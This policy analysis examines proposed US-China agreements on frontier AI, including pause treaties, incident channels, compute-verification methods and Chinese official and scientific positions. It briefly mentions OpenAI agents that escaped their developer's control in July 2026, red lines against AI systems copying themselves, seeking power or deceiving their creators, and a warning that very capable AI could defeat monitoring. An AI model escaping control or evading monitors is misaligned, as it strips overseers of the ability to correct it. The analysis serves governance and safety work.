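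### A Narrow Path

In *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, the campaign group ControlAI proposes a 20-year moratorium on building the most powerful models. Governments would also ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape the environment they run in. Developers of models above a certain size would need licences and would have to show that their models' behaviour was bounded and predictable. Later phases would strengthen the international system, set up a joint research project, and eventually develop powerful AI safely.

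In each country, a regulator sufficiently independent of political decision-making would enforce the rules. It could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

This design fits China's political system badly because Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party leadership and face pressure from ministries, local governments and favoured companies. An attempt in the early 2000s to create an independent electricity regulator ran into this problem. A Chinese AI regulator might follow the treaty at first, then accept an incomplete report on one training run and a weak test of another, until a company was well past the limits.

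Local officials are another problem, because their careers depend partly on growth and investment. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A city that depended on an AI company might protect it in the same way. Companies could also evade the rules without officials' help, for example by training several smaller models below the licensing limit and combining them into a more capable one.

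A version better suited to China would require technical competence and openness to outside checks instead of political independence. China's civil nuclear industry offers a precedent. Its regulators answer to Party-led ministries but also work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that monitors nuclear material. An AI treaty could combine international inspections with central government teams that bypass local governments. It could also offer local officials training and equipment, which would help them and let outsiders see what was happening. Party committees inside AI companies might help enforce the rules if the leadership wanted that.

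These changes would help a Chinese government that intended to comply, but would do much less to stop one that decided to cheat. They might even make cheating easier, because the same central officials would control the inspections. The temptation to cheat could also grow as China made more of its own advanced chips and had less to lose from being cut off. *A Narrow Path* puts off dealing with this danger until its second phase, after the treaty system is in place. A better design would offer China benefits from the start, such as access to monitored chips, a leading role in joint research, and a share of the gains from safe AI.

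### A treaty with a conditional pause

Governments that disagree about when AI will become dangerous might still agree on what to do if it does. On this basis, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a Time essay in late 2024. Members, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to loss of control. The proposal builds on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists recommended, which set out in advance what must be done if a dangerous capability is discovered.

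The essay tries to bridge a dispute about timing. PauseAI wants development to stop now. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the existential risk debate to worrying about the safety of jet aircraft in 1920. If LeCun is right, a conditional treaty would impose little burden, because the pause would not come for a long time. If a sudden breakthrough made AI dangerous within months, its rules would already be in place. A conditional treaty could also help when one government is much more worried than the other, as in the worked example, because the less worried one could sign without expecting to give up much.

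Scholefield and colleagues worked out the treaty's terms in 2025. The pause would begin when AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, found the risks unacceptable, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*. The treaty has no fixed list of warning signs. The institutes would set a compute threshold above which developers would need audits of their models, security and management. Models would be tested during and after training. If the institutes judged a model too dangerous, the country where it was being developed would have to pause the work. Ideally, the rules would also cover military projects.

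Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the institutes. The proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ FLOP, in a treaty drafted by Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10,000 times that (10²⁵) in PauseAI's plan. Crossing the conditional treaty's threshold would lead to closer scrutiny but not an automatic ban, so setting it too low would do less harm than in MIRI's draft.

China would get more from this treaty than from a complete halt. Its companies could keep existing models, develop specialised AI, and try to catch up at the frontier as long as their models passed the tests. In return, China would have to open its most advanced projects to auditors and pause any that failed.

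The institutes would still have to settle the disagreement about timing. The *Time* essay suggests letting developers proceed if they can show that the risk of losing control is below about 0.002 percent a year, a standard it takes from nuclear reactors. Current tests are far too crude to measure that risk so precisely. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's institute says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work they discuss, points out that a model that does well on a test of dangerous biology knowledge may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests more convincing experiments, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could build one with a model's help.

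The treaty would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to convince the institutes that the risk was acceptable. If the institutes applied this standard strictly, they might have to stop nearly all frontier training at once, which LeCun's side wants to avoid. If they instead waited for proof of danger, the pause might come too late, which is why MIRI prefers an immediate limit.

The institutes might also disagree with each other. Security rules may prevent foreign institutes from running the most revealing tests, so the US government could have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on Chinese models, and vice versa. CnAISDA could not enforce its verdicts on Chinese companies. Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to governments and suggest that an international body might carry out inspections.

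They consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives to join, and do not propose strikes on countries that stay out. They discuss a scheme by Robert Trager and others in which countries certified as meeting the standards would restrict trade in AI products with countries that were not. Staying out would be expensive if the scheme covered both the American and Chinese markets.

### Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups

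The remaining proposals would leave both governments free to keep developing frontier AI. One would have them cooperate to stop criminals and terrorists from using it. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) points out that American models had already found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon match them. Criminals or terrorists could then use a model from either country to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. According to a summary in OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026), both governments shared the concern about non-governmental groups but also wanted to avoid stifling innovation.

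Both countries could promise to protect closed models from theft without giving up much. China would give up more by limiting the release of dangerous open-weight models, because its developers rely on open releases. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose keeping open-source policy, export controls and China's access to American models out of the talks. That might make talks easier to sustain, but they would not address open releases, the simplest way for a non-state group to get a powerful model. Scher and colleagues suggest, as one possible early step, joint standards for open-weight models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

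### Shared testing methods

The two countries could also compare how they test AI. MacCarthy and Schonander favour a modest exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, with senior officials and technical experts taking part together. MacCarthy proposes starting by sharing information about risks and how to assess and reduce them, without expecting an agreement at first. Each government would still decide what to do with the results.

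Testers would need to keep some methods secret, because a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests that governments keep some evaluations classified while scientists standardise others for open use. This would give both countries a common way to describe danger, which would be useful under a conditional treaty because they would need to understand and trust each other's results.

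### Rules for AI incidents

Incident rules could be modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of collisions and near misses between their ships and aircraft. It required commanders to keep a safe distance, not to simulate attacks on the other side's ships, and to give notice of dangerous exercises. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy.

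An AI version might require each government to warn the other if a system escaped its developer's control or accidentally attacked foreign computers. If the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese bank, a prompt American warning could have kept Beijing from treating the break-in as deliberate. The main drawback for both countries would be having to admit embarrassing failures. Countries outside the arrangement would face no penalty.

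The comparison with ships is limited because sailors could usually see whose ship had come too close, while a government may not know who is behind a cyberattack or whether an AI system acted on orders. A warning could also reveal secret capabilities. Incident rules would therefore need to define clearly what must be reported. GCSP sees some common ground in existing rules, because California requires developers to report the theft of model weights and certain losses of control, and China requires rapid reporting of serious incidents.

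In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use a closer precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in 1998 to set up regular talks about safety at sea. They conclude from experience with such arrangements that dialogues between the two countries last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow, and both sides see some value in them. Even so, China cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, IAPS proposes a simple but formal system for notification and sharing information, which it considers relatively achievable.

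The naval model could also apply directly to military AI. The American think tank CNAS (2024) recommended extending US-China agreements to uncrewed ships and aircraft, keeping nuclear weapons off them, and creating signals to show when an operator has lost control of one. It considered measures built on existing air and sea rules promising, but noted that successful confidence-building measures had been rare.

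### Would narrow steps lead to larger ones?

Scher and colleagues present early declarations and secure channels as groundwork for a halt. The history of arms control offers some support for starting small. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water later that year. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before their first treaties limiting strategic weapons. But the smaller agreements may not have led to the larger ones, since better relations could have produced both.

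The test ban also shows how a partial agreement can take the place of a complete one. It left out underground tests, partly because they were hard to detect, and both superpowers continued them for more than 25 years. A hotline or an exchange of testing methods could likewise let leaders claim progress on AI while their companies kept racing. The draft from If Anyone Builds It advises against smaller steps that put off a halt, on the grounds that the danger is already clear and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

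Some supporters of narrow talks do not want them to expand. MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly reject an arms-control-style negotiation. Godek and Elmgren's finding also suggests that adding larger aims could make a dialogue less likely to survive. An agreement to limit frontier AI might therefore need separate talks.

Some small steps would still help prepare for a larger agreement. If each government announced its largest training runs, both would gain practice in measuring compute and explaining their projects. Joint tests could help them agree on when a model is too dangerous. An incident channel would do less to bring about limits on training, but the case for opening one does not depend on whether it leads to a treaty.

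## Could each side check that the other was complying?

The United States and China would probably not accept limits on frontier AI without some way to check on each other, because the side that complied could fall behind one that cheated. With current methods, each would have a good chance of finding a secret data centre with 100,000 AI chips, but would often miss one with 1,000. Nobody has yet shown that outsiders can reliably tell what the chips in a declared data centre are computing.

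### Why verification starts with compute

Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms in moments, but compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for checking compute mainly because frontier models need it and large amounts of it can be detected. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments can deny chips to others and measure compute in FLOP.

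Few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced ones. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the fast memory that goes with them. Officials could therefore track most new chips from a handful of factories.

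However, compute is only a rough guide to danger. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that showing that a country kept to a technical limit does not prove the limit was safe.

### How large would a violation be?

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit format. If training uses 40 percent of that, each chip delivers about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, then takes about 29,000 chip-days. The chip draws 700 watts, and the table doubles this to allow for the rest of the server and cooling. The last column shows a run 100 times larger, on the scale of a frontier model.

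| Chips | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 10 months | 79 years |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 495 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training on 16 chips would take two years instead of five. Their estimate is shorter because they assume that the chips use a less precise number format, which about doubles their speed, and that training uses 50 percent of that speed instead of 40 percent.

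A secret frontier-scale run would need a very large site or a lot of time, so an agreement that banned only such runs would be much easier to verify than MIRI's, which a site with 1,000 chips could break in a month. Inspectors would have weeks to act against a site that size, but they would have to find it first. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but they would have to monitor it continuously because it could exceed MIRI's limit in seven hours.

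### Finding the chips

A chip register lists who owns each chip and where it is. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, countries would register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. Registers are among the less intrusive methods, since they reveal how much computing capacity a country has but not how the country uses it. Ansari thinks a register needs more engineering work but no fundamental research.

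The main gap in verification is chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but a cluster that large could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in three days.

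Location checks could show whether a registered chip had moved. The chip would answer coded messages from servers at known places, and the delay in each reply would set a maximum distance between the chip and that server, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that governments could introduce in about a year to check the location, users and uses of exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald add that these methods could also help monitor future international agreements.

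Each side could use satellites, without the other's permission, to look for sites missing from the register. A data centre with 10,000 chips stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

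Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, but usually only if the host country shares them. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Ansari found no published figures on how often power monitoring wrongly flags other work as AI training. A data centre with only 100 chips would be hard to pick out by its power use, because there are millions of commercial customers of similar size.

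Each side should already be able to find most sites with at least 10,000 chips by combining satellites and power records, if nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and confirm that machines are switched off. Governments could send them now, and the IAEA offers a precedent. It supplements its nuclear inspectors with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. But an inspector cannot tell by looking at servers whether they are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Inspectors are also among the most intrusive options, and they may arrive late. Scher and colleagues' draft gives a country 24 hours to admit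 a challenge inspection, and 100,000 chips could reach the training limit three times over in that time.

Monitoring devices could check compliance between visits. Some would be built into the chips, such as counters that record how many operations a chip has performed. H100s already contain counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to prevent owners from falsifying readings. Ansari argues that new devices need only be tamper-evident, meaning that they reveal interference even if they cannot prevent it. IAEA seals work on the same principle.

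Each government would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, explain that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They therefore expect devices outside the chip, such as network taps that record the data chips exchange, to be ready sooner. The two governments could make these together in older, simpler factories. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust.

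Network and power measurements could help inspectors tell training from ordinary use, because training usually makes chips exchange far more data. Ansari reports that software identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in that test were cooperating, and researchers have not systematically tested the software on operators trying to deceive it. New training methods also need less communication between chips, which could make training harder to detect. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

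Inspectors would test whether a developer had described its training truthfully by re-running parts of it. The developer would save snapshots of the model during training, along with a record of the data used. Inspectors would choose a few segments of the training, repeat the calculations and see whether one snapshot led to the next. They would also compare the amount of computing the developer declared with the site's total, which they could estimate from its power use.

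That comparison would have to be very accurate. If inspectors could not account for 1 percent of the computing at a site with 100,000 chips, the missing share would equal the full output of 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Re-running also requires access to code and data, and it cannot reveal undeclared sites. Researchers still need to develop protocols that are both secure and efficient.

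Some pilots have begun. Amodo, a hardware company that develops verification tools, describes two in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Its own pilot repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In the other, run by the startup Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring devices on racks of H100 servers and publishes the results, including failures. Both pilots are far smaller than a frontier data centre.

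### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal violations that power meters and satellites cannot detect, such as banned research that uses little compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Their draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, possibly under the supervision of the researchers' own government. Countries would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum.

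These methods need little new technology, but they intrude on the scientists involved, whose jobs governments might monitor for years. Baker and colleagues consider the methods' effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A small team in a country that punishes leaks severely might keep a violation secret.

Combining methods would make violations easier to detect. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. If three independent methods each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 87.5 percent chance. In practice the figure would be lower, because the same secrecy might defeat more than one method.

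### How long would better tools take?

The main assessments of 2025 and 2026 agree that simple checks could begin soon but that detailed checks on computing need years of work.

| Assessment | Tool | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Avellar and Grunewald | Checks on exported chips | About 1 year |
| Harack and colleagues | New devices beside chips | Possibly several months |
| Harack and colleagues | A full system for data-centre rules | A few years of serious effort |
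| Scher and colleagues | Secure on-chip tools | 2 to 5 years, plus 1 to 2 to retrofit chips |
| Ansari | On-chip metering | 18 months to 4 years, plus 4 to deploy |

The last two estimates are not independent, because both draw on earlier work by Onni Aarne and colleagues. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but warn that determined violators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve several open problems. The location system's $1 million cost does not indicate the cost of full verification, which would also need inspectors, sensors and secure buildings.

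If governments reached an agreement before they could verify how all chips were being used, they could switch off the ones they couldn't check. Inspectors can confirm a shutdown with existing methods, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as a reliable last resort. It would be expensive because many of those chips also serve customers.

A check must also reveal a violation early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the later a secret project began, the less time it would need to catch up. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it broke the agreement at the start, but less than six months if it waited two years.

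The shorter the warning time, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, and doubling it would make cooperation unworkable from the start. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that a long pause would need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in the number of chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow limits on chip production for a similar reason.

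### The hardest cases

If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 1,000 in two years. Satellites can usually find a site of the larger size but would usually miss one of the smaller. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven. Their draft agreement would limit research to prevent such leaps, but a few people with ordinary computers can do some of the restricted work. An agreement without research limits would have to keep lowering its compute threshold and monitor ever smaller sites.

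Very capable AI could weaken verification. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build monitoring systems that such AI could not defeat.

**Smuggled and Chinese-made chips.** By late 2025, smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, according to Scher and colleagues. American export records would not show where these chips ended up, and their owners might not want to declare them. Governments could offer to buy the chips, or let owners keep using them if they moved them to a monitored facility.

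Chips made in China raise a different problem, because foreign suppliers have no sales records for them. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and under the draft, any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not produce frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. A more realistic worry is that a known factory would under-report its output, which would matter more as China's chip industry grew.

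Nobody can recall open-weight models after their release, so inspectors could only try to enforce the limit on further training. In MIRI's draft that limit is 10²³ FLOP, which 100 chips could reach in a month and 16 chips in six months. Satellites and power records are least able to find sites that small. Checking how people use existing models is even harder, so an agreement would be more difficult to verify if developers had already released a model that was dangerous to run.

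Secret military programmes would be hard to check because armed forces and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to refuse inspectors and the most resources for hiding a project. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, but concede that other countries might see this as unfair. Lighter checks would also leave more doubt about the sites that most worried the other side. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited now and still limited after five years of work. They are more optimistic about data centres, so a ban on training superintelligence might be easier to verify than a ban on an autonomous weapon.

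### Can inspectors check without learning secrets?

Giving inspectors more access may also increase the risks to the inspected country. Access to a data centre could reveal a company's training methods, its model's parameters or a government's military plans. It could also show a rival where to aim a cyberattack. These risks could prevent an agreement even if both governments wanted to comply. Gan's model leaves them out because it includes only the resources spent on monitoring.

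Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector, with little disruption to Soviet operations. AI has no comparable instrument for detecting a dangerous system before it does harm.

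The closest technical answer is confidential computing, in which a chip processes data without revealing it even to the machine's owner. An inspector could run an agreed test on a company's private data and see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a version in which more than one organisation kept its data private. Harack thinks it could already work at scale for commercial models. Ansari is more cautious about large training runs, because existing AI chips did not yet support confidential computing across many chips at once.

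Neither would rely on today's version to protect state secrets from the United States or China. For those, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard. It would work in three steps:

1. A developer trains a model at its own site, where approved hardware produces a short code for each piece of data. The code identifies the data without revealing it.
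2. The developer later takes the data to the neutral centre, which uses the codes to confirm that nobody has changed it.
3. The other government's tests run on the data inside the centre, and only the results leave.

The tests would also stay secret, so a developer could not train a model on the questions. The governments would still have to agree on where to put the centre and how to protect it from their own intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty, cost and development time of the networking hardware are uncertain.

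Monitoring equipment that can switch off chips remotely would be useful against a violator, but whoever controlled it could also threaten another country's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Ansari doubts that many countries would accept remote shutdown in any case.

Governments can make future inspections less risky before they agree on any limits. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI chips away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could later check the chips without seeing the equipment. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

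## Does China want an agreement, and would it keep one?

China's leaders say they want international rules that keep AI under human control. But they have not proposed any limit on frontier training, and in September 2026 they rejected American calls to slow down. Their record under other agreements suggests they would refuse an AI agreement that fixed China in second place. If they did sign an AI agreement, their compliance would probably depend on whether outsiders could detect violations.

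### What Chinese leaders say

When Xi Jinping launched China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, he called for AI to stay under human control. In a keynote speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he said countries should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026). He reportedly repeated the point to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November (Xiong, 2026). China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026).

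"Human control" can refer to quite different dangers. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six risks from AI, which the Chinese finance site 金融界 summarised in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026):

- fake videos and other propaganda that threaten the political system
- automated cyberattacks
- espionage and leaks of sensitive data
- foreign monopolies over AI technology
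- disruption of social order
- AI-enabled warfare

Loss of control is not on the list. Chen's worry about cyberattacks overlaps with American concerns, though, and the essay named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that attacks were entering a new stage. An agreement to keep such models away from criminals would therefore address a danger that Chinese security officials already recognise, while one to prevent superintelligence would require them to act on a danger they seem to rank lower.

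Other Chinese officials have come closer to voicing the fear of losing control. On 14 September TC260, a national standards committee working under the CAC, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its development will outrun their ability to foresee and control it. One of the framework's five principles concerns preventing loss of control. But the committee also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, and the framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), described it as a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies.

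China's main diplomatic text on AI is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025. One of its thirteen points covers safety and calls for risk assessments, a testing system, shared information about threats, and emergency response. Most of the others concern spreading the technology through infrastructure, data, open-source software and help for poorer countries. The plan contains no compute limit, conditions for a pause or inspections, so it would support exchanges on testing much more directly than a treaty like the one MIRI has proposed.

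### Why China prefers the United Nations

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, when asked whether talks with the United States would be enough. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo also said China was willing to keep talking to Washington. The UN suits China because developing countries, many of them friendly to Beijing, hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and China has a veto in the Security Council. China can also present itself there as the champion of countries with little AI of their own. In the July speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years.

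China has also created its own international body. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They agreed to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

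Accounts of WAICO's relationship to the UN differ. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) presents it as an attempt to shape the rules from outside the UN system. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Xinhua, 2026).

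WAICO could help spread safety standards to countries that use Chinese models, but it is poorly placed to limit frontier AI because the United States is not a member. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, but a binding agreement among them could take years. Limits on frontier training would probably have to start with the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues propose. Guo's answer suggests that China does not object to bilateral talks, provided they do not replace wider ones.

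### What the Chinese state does

Speeches require little sacrifice from a government, so its willingness to give up growth, money or military advantage would be better evidence that it takes the danger seriously.

The Chinese state supports work on frontier risks. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework covers misuse in cyberattacks and biology, and loss of control. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and lower "yellow lines" that call for stronger safeguards. The laboratory tested a range of Chinese and American models and found that none crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. In Beijing, an institute led by the scientist Zeng Yi has built a safety test that covers 94 classes of threat.

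Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, also signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and protect their data. Xue Lan, who helped organise an updated version in Shanghai in 2025, listed these commitments among the layers of China's AI governance system in remarks transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. The commitments are useful for showing what companies accept in principle, but they do not oblige anyone to delay a model, and a company that ignored them would face no set penalty.

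The government has put much more effort into getting people to use AI. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the government's AI Plus initiative as a national strategy for spreading AI through industry, research, government and daily life. The State Council's August 2025 plan set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Chinese AI products had over 500 million users by June 2026, according to Chen's essay.

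AI Plus is weaker evidence against an agreement than it first appears. A country can put existing models into every factory without training a superintelligence, and even MIRI's draft would let people go on using the models they have. Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not yet set on a race to superintelligence, which fits this emphasis on applications. But the programme gives ministries, local governments and companies a reason to resist anything that slows the supply of better models. Strict limits on open-weight models would also make it harder to defend the open releases that Xi praised in July.

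Military AI is a more serious obstacle. Chen wrote that whoever uses algorithms to sense, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative in battle, and pointed to the use of AI in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel. China's armed forces have planned for what they call "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint for responsible military use of AI. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint.

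China has called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but its definition covers only weapons that nobody can switch off once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that can learn to exceed human expectations. Almost no military wants such a weapon, so the ban would allow nearly all current programmes to continue.

China's leadership can impose heavy costs on technology companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares, days before what would have been the largest share sale in history, and the following April they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). If the Chinese government believed frontier AI threatened its own survival, it could probably halt private training runs faster than the American government could. But it has not yet asked its leading developers for a comparable sacrifice to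 prevent loss of control over AI.

### What Chinese scientists argue

Several of China's best-known AI scientists take extinction risk seriously. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has warned of existential risks. He helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Other red lines covered AI systems seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving their creators.

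Yao, Zeng and Xue also signed a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. At the meeting Sanders held in April 2026, where Xue also spoke, Zeng explained that nobody yet has scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough, and that the world is not ready for it. Zeng also doubted that anyone could prove an AI system completely safe, and compared the problem to the limits on mathematical proof that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing discovered. But Zeng did not oppose powerful AI itself, and hoped that a better design could produce a superintelligence that cared about people.

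In the Pekingnology transcript, Xue gave three reasons why governments have not cooperated better: AI risks are very uncertain, the technology changes faster than its rules, and rivalry keeps the main AI powers apart. Xue also objected to the idea of a race between the United States and China, because a breakthrough elsewhere could change the whole field. These positions are moderate and leave room for joint safety standards without requiring either country to stop developing AI.

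Observers disagree about how much these scientists influence policy. Xue and Zeng served on the national committee that developed China's AI governance principles, and Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise Yao's teaching and research. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that year that concern about catastrophic risks had spread from scientists into official documents. The passage on self-improvement in Framework 3.0 is consistent with his argument.

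A sceptic can answer that the government has not endorsed the ban these scientists support, and that the Chinese experts foreigners meet are mostly those who attend international safety meetings, who may be unusually worried. Some advisers with equally good access disagree with them. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than a few company chiefs, to set the pace. Gong suggested treating AI like civil aviation, which has strict safety requirements but still encourages innovation.

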